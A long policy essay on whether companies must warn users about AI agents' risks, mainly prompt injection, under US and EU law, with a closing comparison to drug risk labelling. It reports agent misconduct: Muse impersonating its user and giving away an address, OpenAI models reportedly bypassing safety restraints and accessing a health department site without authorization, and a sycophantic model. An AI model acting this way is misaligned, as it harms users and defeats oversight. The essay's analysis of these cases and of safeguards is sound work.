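If a company must disclose something to avoid deceiving people, the FTC expects the disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous". The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013) applies this standard to online advertising. The law firm Alston & Bird (2022) summarized the main considerations as whether the disclosure is prominent, close to the claim and unavoidable. In 2000 the FTC had asked for disclosures "near" the claim and, when possible, on the same screen. In 2013 it tightened "near" to "as close as possible".

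A disclosure behind a link may fail because people can see the claim without opening the link. The FTC told advertisers not to use links for disclosures about cost or "certain health and safety issues", and to label other links clearly. Meta's launch post for Muse would do poorly by this standard. Meta advertised security in the post and left the admission of mistakes to a linked document. The link was worded "a deeper look", so readers could not tell that it led to a warning.

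The 2013 document is nonbinding guidance, and in 2022 the FTC asked for comments on revising it. The FTC took a similar position in its 2023 guides on endorsements, which define "clear and conspicuous" as "difficult to miss". Enforcement is limited because customers can't sue under section 5 and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation. Many states have similar laws that do let customers sue.

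### California requires some specific statements

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) leaves less to interpretation. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that operate companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs.

California's companion chatbot law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one, according to the law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Operators must always give this disclosure to users they know are minors, and must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Skadden advised companies to disclose even when it seems obvious that the chatbot isn't human, because the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person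 test and customers can sue.

Operators must also show every user a statement that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". According to ZwillGen, another law firm, the law doesn't specify the statement's form or timing. The statement doesn't identify a specific danger, so a parent who reads it won't learn from it that lawmakers were worried about chatbots encouraging suicide. Other parts of the law are more informative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that operators must publish their procedures for preventing such content and for directing users to crisis helplines.

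SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so it probably doesn't cover a typical browser agent. Another California law, SB 53, covers developers of the most powerful models. Since 1 January 2026, the largest of them have had to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. A risk counts as catastrophic if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than the theft of a subscriber's email would cause.

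An older California law, in effect since 2019, forbids people from using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale. Lawmakers wrote it for people who deliberately run bots, and it fits badly when an agent passes itself off as its user without being asked to, as Muse did when it messaged the buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard, "Yep, I'm here!" The law requires an intent to mislead, but Robb didn't know that Muse had sent the message, and he lives in Toronto rather than California.

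### The EU has more specific rules, but some start late

| Rule | Who must tell whom | What | In what form | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems tell the organizations and professionals who use them | Tested accuracy and security, known limits and foreseeable risks | Concise, complete, correct and clear instructions | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
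| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers tell anyone who interacts directly with the system | That it is AI | A clear notice by the first interaction | 2 August 2026 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturers tell consumers | How to use the product safely | Clear instructions in a language consumers easily understand | 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex II | Manufacturers tell users | Circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks | Clear instructions, on paper or online | 11 December 2027 |
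| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers tell affected users, and sometimes all users | Weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | No fixed form | 11 September 2026 |

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the most detail. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must state the levels of accuracy and cybersecurity it has tested for and what could reduce them. For an agent, this might well include an attack success rate. The provider must also describe foreseeable uses and misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

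Few users of consumer agents will benefit from Article 13 of the EU AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a general browser agent doesn't normally count as one. It also requires companies to inform only "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

The article has not taken effect either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

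Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and EU lawmakers did not postpone this duty. They gave extra time under Article 50, until 2 December 2026, only for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 to agents. When an agent negotiates or writes to someone, it should disclose that it is AI and name the person it acts for. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization. Companies often can't predict who an agent will interact with, so the Commission wants them to build agents that identify themselves whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

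The Commission says a company can't rely on a notice that appears only in its terms, its documentation or behind a web address, and that calling the product an "assistant" isn't enough. One prominent notice will usually do. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including those where people need to keep control of what an agent does, but warns that too many notices lead to "banner blindness", its term for habituation.

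Under these guidelines, the man who went to Robb's home would have known that he was writing to software. Neither he nor Robb would have learned that the software might give away an address or follow a hidden instruction, because Article 50(1) requires companies to disclose only that it is AI. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the article itself doesn't mention naming the person behind an agent, so the EU's Court of Justice could reject that part of the Commission's reading.

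The General Product Safety Regulation mainly covers dangers to consumers' health and safety. It could plausibly apply to an agent that orders the wrong medicine, but it fits a stolen password less well. It is also uncertain whether software sold without a device counts as a product under the regulation.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act fits prompt injection much better. Annex II requires manufacturers to tell users about "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, including foreseeable misuse of the product. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

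Whether the act covers an agent depends partly on where the software runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance from July 2026 includes software that people obtain and run on their own devices, but not software that they only access remotely. An agent on the company's servers might therefore not be covered if people use it through a website. If they use it through a downloaded app, the app is a product, and the law firm CMS notes that the act covers a product together with its remote data processing. So customers could have a right to be told about a danger if they use the app, but not if they face the same danger through the website.

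### A browser agent and prompt injection

Suppose a company releases a new browser in the United States and the EU in December 2026. People download it to their computers, and its built-in agent can shop and send email from their accounts. The launch page calls the browser "safe and secure". In its own tests, the company found that hidden instructions sometimes hijack the agent, and it published the results in a system card.

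In the United States, a company's strongest duty to disclose comes from its own advertising. If it advertises an agent as "safe and secure," reasonable customers would probably want to know that a web page can make the agent act against them, so the company should say this right beside the claim. Disclosing it only in the system card wouldn't be enough, because few people who see the claim will ever open the card.

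The company could also delete the claim. The FTC would then have to argue that silence about the danger was unfair, as in the tractor case, and the company would have no clear duty to put a warning on the setup screen. A company that boasts about security therefore has stricter duties under American law than one that never mentions it. This makes some sense, because a boast can make people careless, but people who use the second company's browser need the information just as much.

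In the EU, general consumer law currently gives the best argument that companies must disclose known dangers. As the European Commission points out in its guidelines, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. These expressly include risks, and the directive counts information as omitted if a company hides it or provides it too late. A warning that appears only after someone has paid and connected an email account would probably be too late. However, the directive doesn't mention prompt injection, and an authority would first have to decide that the average consumer needs to know about it.

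Article 50 would require the company to make clear that the agent is AI, which its users presumably know. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act could require more, but only if attackers were already hijacking the browser's agent. If prompt injection counts as a "vulnerability" under the act, the company would then have to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

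Annex II starts to apply on 11 December 2027. A browser released before that date must comply only if the company later modifies it substantially, which is quite likely for an agent that gains new abilities every few months. The company might still argue that it has nothing to disclose. The act defines a significant cybersecurity risk as one with "a high likelihood of an incident" that could have a severe impact, and in recent tests of some agents, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded.

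That argument seems weak, since attackers can repeat an attack on many users with little effort. Annex II also requires companies to disclose the circumstances that may lead to a significant risk. Letting the agent read unknown websites while it is signed in to a bank is such a circumstance, even if the risk is low in other uses.

Annex II would not require companies to show the warning on the screen, though. The act requires instructions to be "clear, understandable, intelligible and legible" and lets companies provide them online. Google's help page for Gemini Spark, which explains hijacking after the directions for deleting data, might well comply. The FTC's advertising standard is stricter about where disclosures appear.

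Another part of the act gives companies a reason to word such a page cautiously. Annex I requires them, where applicable, to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If regulators treated every remaining weakness to prompt injection as a known exploitable vulnerability, nobody could legally sell a browser agent, however good the warning. They will more likely ask whether the company has reduced the risk enough, because the act ties the requirement to a risk assessment. But until they make this clear, a company's lawyers may worry that a frank description of the danger will look like an admission that the product breaks the law.

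Calling the browser "experimental" would not avoid the problem. The act lets companies offer unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for a limited testing period and with a visible sign that it doesn't comply.

### The US Constitution limits required warnings

A legislature could require every browser agent to display a warning about prompt injection. In the United States, companies could challenge such a law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

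The main test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and doesn't unduly burden the business. If a required statement doesn't qualify, courts apply a tougher test that many laws fail.

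Whether the easier test applies depends partly on whether the required disclosure is uncontroversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded abortions, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and the subject was plainly controversial. The court added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long considered permissible.

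Warnings about social media have run into the same problem. A Colorado law would have required platforms to show users under 18 a notice about social media's effects on their brains and health after an hour's use in a day, and every half hour after that. In November 2025, in *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The industry group that sued disputed the science behind the notices, and the judge did not accept that they were uncontroversial. In 2024, a federal appeals court had stopped Texas from requiring health warnings on pornography sites for a similar reason.

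A warning about prompt injection would be easier to defend than one about social media. Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all acknowledge that hidden instructions can hijack an agent. A company would struggle to call a statement controversial after publishing it on its own help page. A label saying that agents are "not proven safe" would be harder to defend, because companies could reasonably dispute what "safe" means.

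The size and frequency of a required warning can also affect whether it survives a legal challenge. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule that health warnings fill 20% of each advertisement for sugary drinks, because the city had not shown that it needed such a large warning. Requiring a brief notice when someone first connects an account would be legally safer than requiring a full-screen warning before every task. Research on habituation also supports showing warnings less often, because people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

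EU lawmakers have more freedom to require warnings. In 2016 the Court of Justice upheld a rule requiring health warnings to cover 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs.

### Does mandatory disclosure work?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure laws usually fail. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they reviewed required disclosures in areas such as loans, medical treatment and privacy. They found that people seldom read the disclosures, often misunderstood what they did read, and rarely made better decisions because of them.

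Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe two problems with the amount of disclosure. They call it overload when a single disclosure is too long to absorb, and accumulation when people meet far too many disclosures in a day, even if each one is short. Lawmakers who add a notice usually think about the danger it describes, not about how many other notices people already receive. New mandates are also popular because they cost the government little and seem to respect people's freedom to choose.

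They doubt that simpler language can make disclosure work, because a shorter form doesn't make a complicated decision simpler. They also think disclosure can do harm. It lets lawmakers appear to have dealt with a problem that needed a stronger rule, and it can help a company defend itself against the customers it was supposed to inform.

The NameDrop experiments support the claim that people seldom read disclosures, and Google's test of a rewritten browser warning supports doubts about whether simpler language helps.

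Defenders reply that this sets the wrong standard. Richard Craswell, in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Successes or Failures* (2013), distinguishes disclosures that help people choose among existing products from those that push sellers to improve them. A disclosure can push sellers to improve their products even if most customers don't read it, as long as sellers fear the reaction of those who do. Craswell also argues that a disclosure should be compared with having none, since even a poorly understood one may be better than nothing.

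In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when the information fits into decisions people already make. Their examples include the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants must display in their windows. A diner can understand an "A" or a "C" in a second and walk to another restaurant.

The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades is weaker than it once looked. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that after the grades were introduced, restaurants' inspection scores rose and fewer people went to the hospital with food poisoning. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues attributed the fall in hospital cases to the end of an unrelated salmonella outbreak in Southern California. Laws that make companies report data breaches have somewhat better support. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity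 theft from breaches by about 6%.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem right about users, since a required paragraph on prompt injection probably won't change what most people do with a browser agent. They seem less convincing about companies. If every company had to publish its failure rate on the same test, reviewers and corporate buyers could compare products, and a company with a bad result would have a reason to fix it. None of the rules that would apply to the browser agent requires this. Under Annex II, a company must describe the circumstances that create a risk, but it can do so without giving any numbers.

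The warning that disclosure can replace stronger rules applies less to the Cyber Resilience Act than to a law that requires only a notice, because companies must also meet the act's security requirements, whatever they tell their users.

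## Does a warning shift responsibility from the company to the user?

A warning shifts less legal responsibility than its wording may suggest. A company that clearly warned its customers can defend itself against a claim that it failed to warn them, but it may still be liable for a product it could have made safer. Product liability law also may not help many users of AI agents, because it mainly covers injuries and damaged property, while a hijacked agent is more likely to leak messages or lose money.

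### Engineers warn only about what they can't remove

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, then put a guard between people and whatever they couldn't remove, and use a warning only for what remains. ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machines, follows this order. The maker of a paper shredder, for example, can make the slot too narrow for fingers, add a switch that stops the blades when someone opens the lid, and print a warning about neckties. Unlike the narrow slot, the warning protects only people who notice it, understand it and act on it.

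| Measure | What it could mean for an agent that reads email | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The agent can't send anything while it reads strangers' messages | Users who need replies sent turn the restriction off |
| Guard | Separate software blocks suspicious actions | An attacker gets past the software |
| Warn | The company tells users that an email can hijack the agent | Users miss the message or forget it |

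Nobody knows how to make an agent that reads outside text immune to prompt injection, but a company can limit what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI did this when it gave dots read-only tools for research the user hadn't requested.

An approval prompt depends on the user's judgment, as a warning does, although it also blocks the action until the user answers, as a guard would. It is a weak guard if people approve almost everything. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than a second model did.

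OpenAI's help page about Elevated Risk labels follows the engineers' order of protections first and warnings second. It lists existing protections, such as sandboxing, monitoring and measures to stop data theft through web addresses, and describes the label as an addition to them. OpenClaw comes closer to reversing that order. It shows a blunt warning at setup, and its default usually lets the agent run commands without approval.

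### American law can require a safer design as well as a warning

State courts make most American product liability law. Many of them draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a non-binding summary of the law written by judges, lawyers and professors. It lists three kinds of product defect: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

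Section 2(c) of the Restatement sets out a product maker's legal duty to warn users about foreseeable dangers. Under this section, a product is defective if its maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings that could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm, and the omission makes the product "not reasonably safe".

That wording leaves courts a lot of discretion. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, supports James Henderson and Aaron Twerski's proposal to require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative warning. This would be easy in a case like Matt Robb's, where Muse could have told him that "always allow" let it give buyers his address. It would be harder for someone who complains only that a company should have been more open about risk.

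Under the current Restatement of Torts, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant risk. This rejects the position of the 1965 Restatement, which let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning, and treated a product as acceptable if it was safe for anyone who did. *Remove Child Before Washing* compares the two versions. To show that a design is defective, the injured person has to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*.

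The Restatement gives the example of a worker who loses his balance on the back of a garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because the warning was no help once he slipped.

Some legal scholars object that this rule rewards people who ignore clear instructions and weakens personal responsibility. The objection is reasonable when the instruction is as simple as unplugging a machine before opening it, but much less persuasive when the instruction is to constantly watch an agent that works in the background, because a user who does so loses most of the agent's benefit.

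A user who sued would still have to identify an alternative design. Lockdown Mode shows that OpenAI can block many of the routes by which stolen data leaves ChatGPT, but it does this partly by turning off agent mode, and a court might well call that a different product. Limiting the agent to read-only research is a better candidate because the agent can still do much of its work.

Companies generally don't have to warn about obvious or widely known dangers, such as the sharpness of a knife. A company could argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. It would have more trouble making that argument about prompt injection, since users can't see hidden text and many have probably never heard of the attack. A company can still be responsible for an obvious danger if it could reasonably have made the design safer.

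The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a company must warn existing customers if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on whether the company knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people who are probably unaware of it and reach them with a warning they can act on, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Not every state accepts this duty, but where it applies, companies that sell agents have few excuses for not warning users. Unlike a toolmaker, which may not know who bought its drill, Meta can message every Muse user, and it reportedly planned to do so less than three weeks after launch.

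A user who proves that a warning was inadequate may still have to prove that a better one would have prevented the harm. Mark Geistfeld's *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* argues that courts should presume that it would have, because sellers otherwise have too little reason to warn. Most courts did so at the time of the paper, which discusses a draft of the current Restatement. A company could try to rebut the presumption with research showing that people approve nearly everything they are asked to. But the same research would undermine its defense of the design, since a company that expects users to ignore warnings can't reasonably rely on them to make the product safe.

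### Software may not count as a product, and lost money may not count as harm

The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible things, so courts disagree about software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot app could be a product in a liability claim, as eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* notes. The ruling covered defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed.

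In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information it supplies. The second argument would be weaker for an agent that deletes someone's files, because the harm comes from what the software did rather than from anything the user read.

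Most states also keep purely financial losses out of product liability law and leave them to contracts. OpenAI says it offers Elevated Risk features outside its standard warranties. Under the Restatement, a seller can't use such a disclaimer to defeat a claim for physical injury. But if a hijacked agent sends a user's money to a thief, the contract may be the user's main protection, and the disclaimer weakens it.

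### In the EU, companies can't escape liability by listing dangers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. An older agent can come under the rules if a software update substantially modifies it.

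An injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, so a promise of security on a launch page can count against the company.

The directive's recitals explain its rules and guide courts in interpreting them. Recital 31 says that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". It also says courts should consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make with machinery because they aren't concentrating. A user who approves a dangerous request by reflex after 50 harmless ones seems to fit that description.

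According to Recital 32, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, and a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective. The company can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker who hid the instructions, or exclude it in its terms of service. A contract note like OpenAI's would therefore have no effect on claims under the directive.

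A warning can still shift some responsibility to the user. Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. Someone who read a clear warning, had an easy way to follow it and ignored it might receive less. The case for a reduction is weaker if the person clicked past a vague warning.

The directive covers fewer kinds of loss than these rules might suggest. The table assumes that the agent is defective and caused the loss.

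| What the agent does | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Orders the wrong medicine, which makes the user ill | Yes |
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| Deletes files that the user also needs for work | No |
| Leaks private messages | Not for the leak alone |
| Sends money to a thief | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |

Companies' warnings about prompt injection most often mention stolen data and unwanted payments, which the directive mostly doesn't cover. The EU's data protection law may provide compensation for a leak, and national laws may cover some of the other losses. The directive also doesn't apply to free open-source software developed outside commercial activity, which could exclude some versions of OpenClaw.

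If users present a plausible claim, a court can help them prove it by ordering the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### American courts have not yet decided whether AI warnings were adequate

The best-known American lawsuits concern conversations with chatbots, not hijacked agents. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her claims included failure to warn, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed she had settled with the company, its founders and Google. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune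 (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. No jury considered whether Character.AI should have warned the family.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California after the suicide of their son Adam. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege failure to warn under both strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and negligence. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated their suit with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

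Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence without being asked, or that it could cause addiction in teenagers (Florida Attorney General, 2026). In a separate count, he alleges that the design itself was defective, so a better warning wouldn't necessarily have satisfied the state. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court.

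Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction, citing cases in which OpenAI's models had bypassed safety restraints. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the cases included a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face and an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department's site. OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the suit and the motion as undecided.

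### Do warnings let companies pass risk to users?

OpenAI's warranty note on labeled features is the clearest sign that a warning can shift responsibility to the user. In its defense, OpenAI says it wants users to decide for themselves, and the label supplements real safeguards. But users get no lower price or compensation fund in exchange for the weaker warranty.

A company that has disclosed a danger may also feel freer to take risks. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with financial advice. Participants earned more the more accurately they guessed the value of a jar of coins. Advisers with better information suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the participant guessed too high, and in one version of the experiment they had to disclose this.

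Advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed their interest. The people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, so they earned less than people who had received no disclosure. The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and that others felt disclosure gave them moral permission to mislead. An experiment on house prices in Pittsburgh had similar results.

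Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisers gained only if participants picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended that roll without disclosing their interest, 52% of participants followed the advice. When they disclosed their interest, 81% did. Participants trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to comply if they could choose in private or after a delay.

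These experiments apply only loosely to companies that sell agents, because the advisers disclosed a conflict of interest rather than a dangerous product, and people don't worry about offending software. Later experiments have also found that disclosure sometimes makes advisers more careful. Moral permission applies better, because a product team could use the warning to justify a risky default. OpenClaw's description of its default as intentional and "not a vulnerability by itself" might reflect this reasoning, but nobody has tested whether warnings lead AI companies to release riskier products.

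### Does the threat of lawsuits discourage candor?

Plaintiffs may use a company's warnings against it. The Florida Attorney General's complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew about the danger. The report said that unsafe input could lead the model to give "advice on committing crimes". The complaint also quotes a post in which OpenAI admitted that a version of GPT-4o had been too eager to please. Proof that a company knew about a danger can also increase what it has to pay if it loses. The state has reserved the right to seek punitive damages, and Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

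In that complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI described a danger to researchers and didn't warn customers about it. The state isn't suing OpenAI for writing the report. A cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to publish less, but OpenAI could instead reduce its legal risk by putting the same information in the product.

Staying silent about a danger also protects a company less than it seems to. Plaintiffs can demand internal test results, and a company that runs no tests can still lose if it should have known about the danger. Under the EU directive, a company can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defense. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. Prompt injection is already so widely documented that a company could hardly use this defense for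 the general danger, even if it had written nothing about it.

Some rules protect companies that improve their warnings. In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a warning added after an accident to prove that the product needed one. Under the EU directive, an update likewise doesn't by itself show that the earlier version was defective.

There is little evidence about liability's effect on AI companies' openness. OpenAI published its appendix on dots, in which it admitted that it was still addressing known vulnerabilities, the day after Florida asked for the injunction. The lawsuits clearly had not stopped it from disclosing problems, though nobody outside the company knows what its lawyers removed. Hospitals provide an imperfect comparison. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, and Kachalia and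 colleagues reported in 2010 that new malpractice claims fell by about a third. But claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, and admitting an error to one patient is different from warning millions of customers in advance.

Liability may worsen warnings more than it discourages them. H2O's *Products Liability*, part of an open casebook for law students, points out that warnings cost so little that leaving one out can easily look negligent, while too many can confuse people or make them stop paying attention. A company that worries only about lawsuits could therefore add a vague warning to every screen.

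A vague warning may not protect the company. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. He explained that whether a company failed to warn depends on the specific risks it knew about, and that harm to others may differ from self-harm in this respect. By the same reasoning, a warning that an agent "can make mistakes" would be a poor defense for a company that knew a stranger's email could hijack the agent.

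## What would an honest account of an agent's risks tell users?

Users who read that an agent "can make mistakes" don't learn how often it makes them or how much harm one could do. Doctors and drug companies have had to describe uncertain harms for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have tested which descriptions patients understand. Much of what they learned applies to agents, although agents, unlike drugs, have attackers looking for new ways to make them fail.

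### A number has to say what it counts

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reports that patients judge a risk more accurately from numbers than from words, even though some prefer words. But people misread a number if they don't know what it counts. When a doctor says that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems, the doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take it have them. Some patients may instead think that they will have problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

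An attack success rate of 1% means that 1% of the attacks in a particular test succeeded. A customer could similarly misread it as 1% of tasks, emails or users.

Relative figures mislead in another way. An advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor promised to cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) uses it as an example of exaggeration, because the risk over four years fell only from 2.8% to 1.5%. (The article accidentally swaps the two figures.) OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra has a similar weakness because it gives comparisons instead of rates.

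Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked advice on presenting risks against 316 papers. They found strong evidence for giving risks out of the same total, such as 3 in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000, and against using "1 in X", which makes a risk seem larger. They also concluded that researchers know too little about how to communicate uncertainty, which makes it harder to describe agents' risks because their failure rates are very uncertain.

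Natural frequencies, which are simple counts out of a whole group, help when one probability depends on another. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 emails contain an attack, and that a detector flags nine of those ten. It also flags 1% of the harmless emails, which is about 100. Only nine of the roughly 109 flagged emails are dangerous. A company could truthfully advertise that this detector catches 90% of attacks, even though more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever attacks are rare.

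### The drug facts box puts benefits beside harms

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch developed the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares people who took a drug with people who didn't. The figures come mainly from the reviews that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes before approving a drug. These reviews are public but typically hundreds of pages long, so they help patients about as little as a system card helps most people who use an agent.

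The box for Abilify as an add-on drug for depression shows that it helped an additional 11% of people and caused akathisia, a severe restlessness, in an additional 21%. The company's advertisement had no figures for the benefit and listed akathisia among milder problems such as headache.

In 2009, the team published two randomized trials of the box. Some participants saw drug advertisements with the box, and the rest saw the same advertisements with the usual small-print summary. The first trial had 231 participants and used advertisements for two heartburn drugs. The second had 219 and used advertisements for two heart disease drugs, one of them a statin. The results in the table come from Schwartz and Woloshin, Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, and HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*.

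| What participants did | With the box | With the usual summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew that it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Knew how much the statin reduced the risk | 72% | 9% |

Without the box, 65% of participants in the second trial overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. (Wiencke and HealthDay disagree about whether the last row refers to heart attacks or deaths.)

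Part of the box's advantage was almost guaranteed, because the usual summary left out figures that participants needed. The result for choosing a drug is more impressive, since people had to apply what they had read. Still, an advertisement for an invented drug is very different from a real prescription. Schwartz and Woloshin also later declared that they had founded and held shares in a company, Informulary. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a group writing a guideline on health information found only two small trials of fact boxes that it could include. Both had positive results, but the group didn't think that was enough for a clear recommendation.

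The FDA told Congress in *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* that it would not require the box, although its own research partly supported the case for it. In a study of about 5,000 people with heartburn, 75% to 89% of those shown a box could correctly report its figures, depending on the question, compared with 0% to 23% of those whose advertisement had no numbers. The FDA thought that no single format could fit drugs with several uses and conflicting trials, but accepted that a box might work for a drug with one use and straightforward evidence.

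A general-purpose agent poses the same problem as the difficult drugs, since one that connects to thousands of apps has thousands of uses. A company could get around it by writing a separate box for each major power it gives the agent, such as reading email or spending money.

### A label is only as good as the checks behind it

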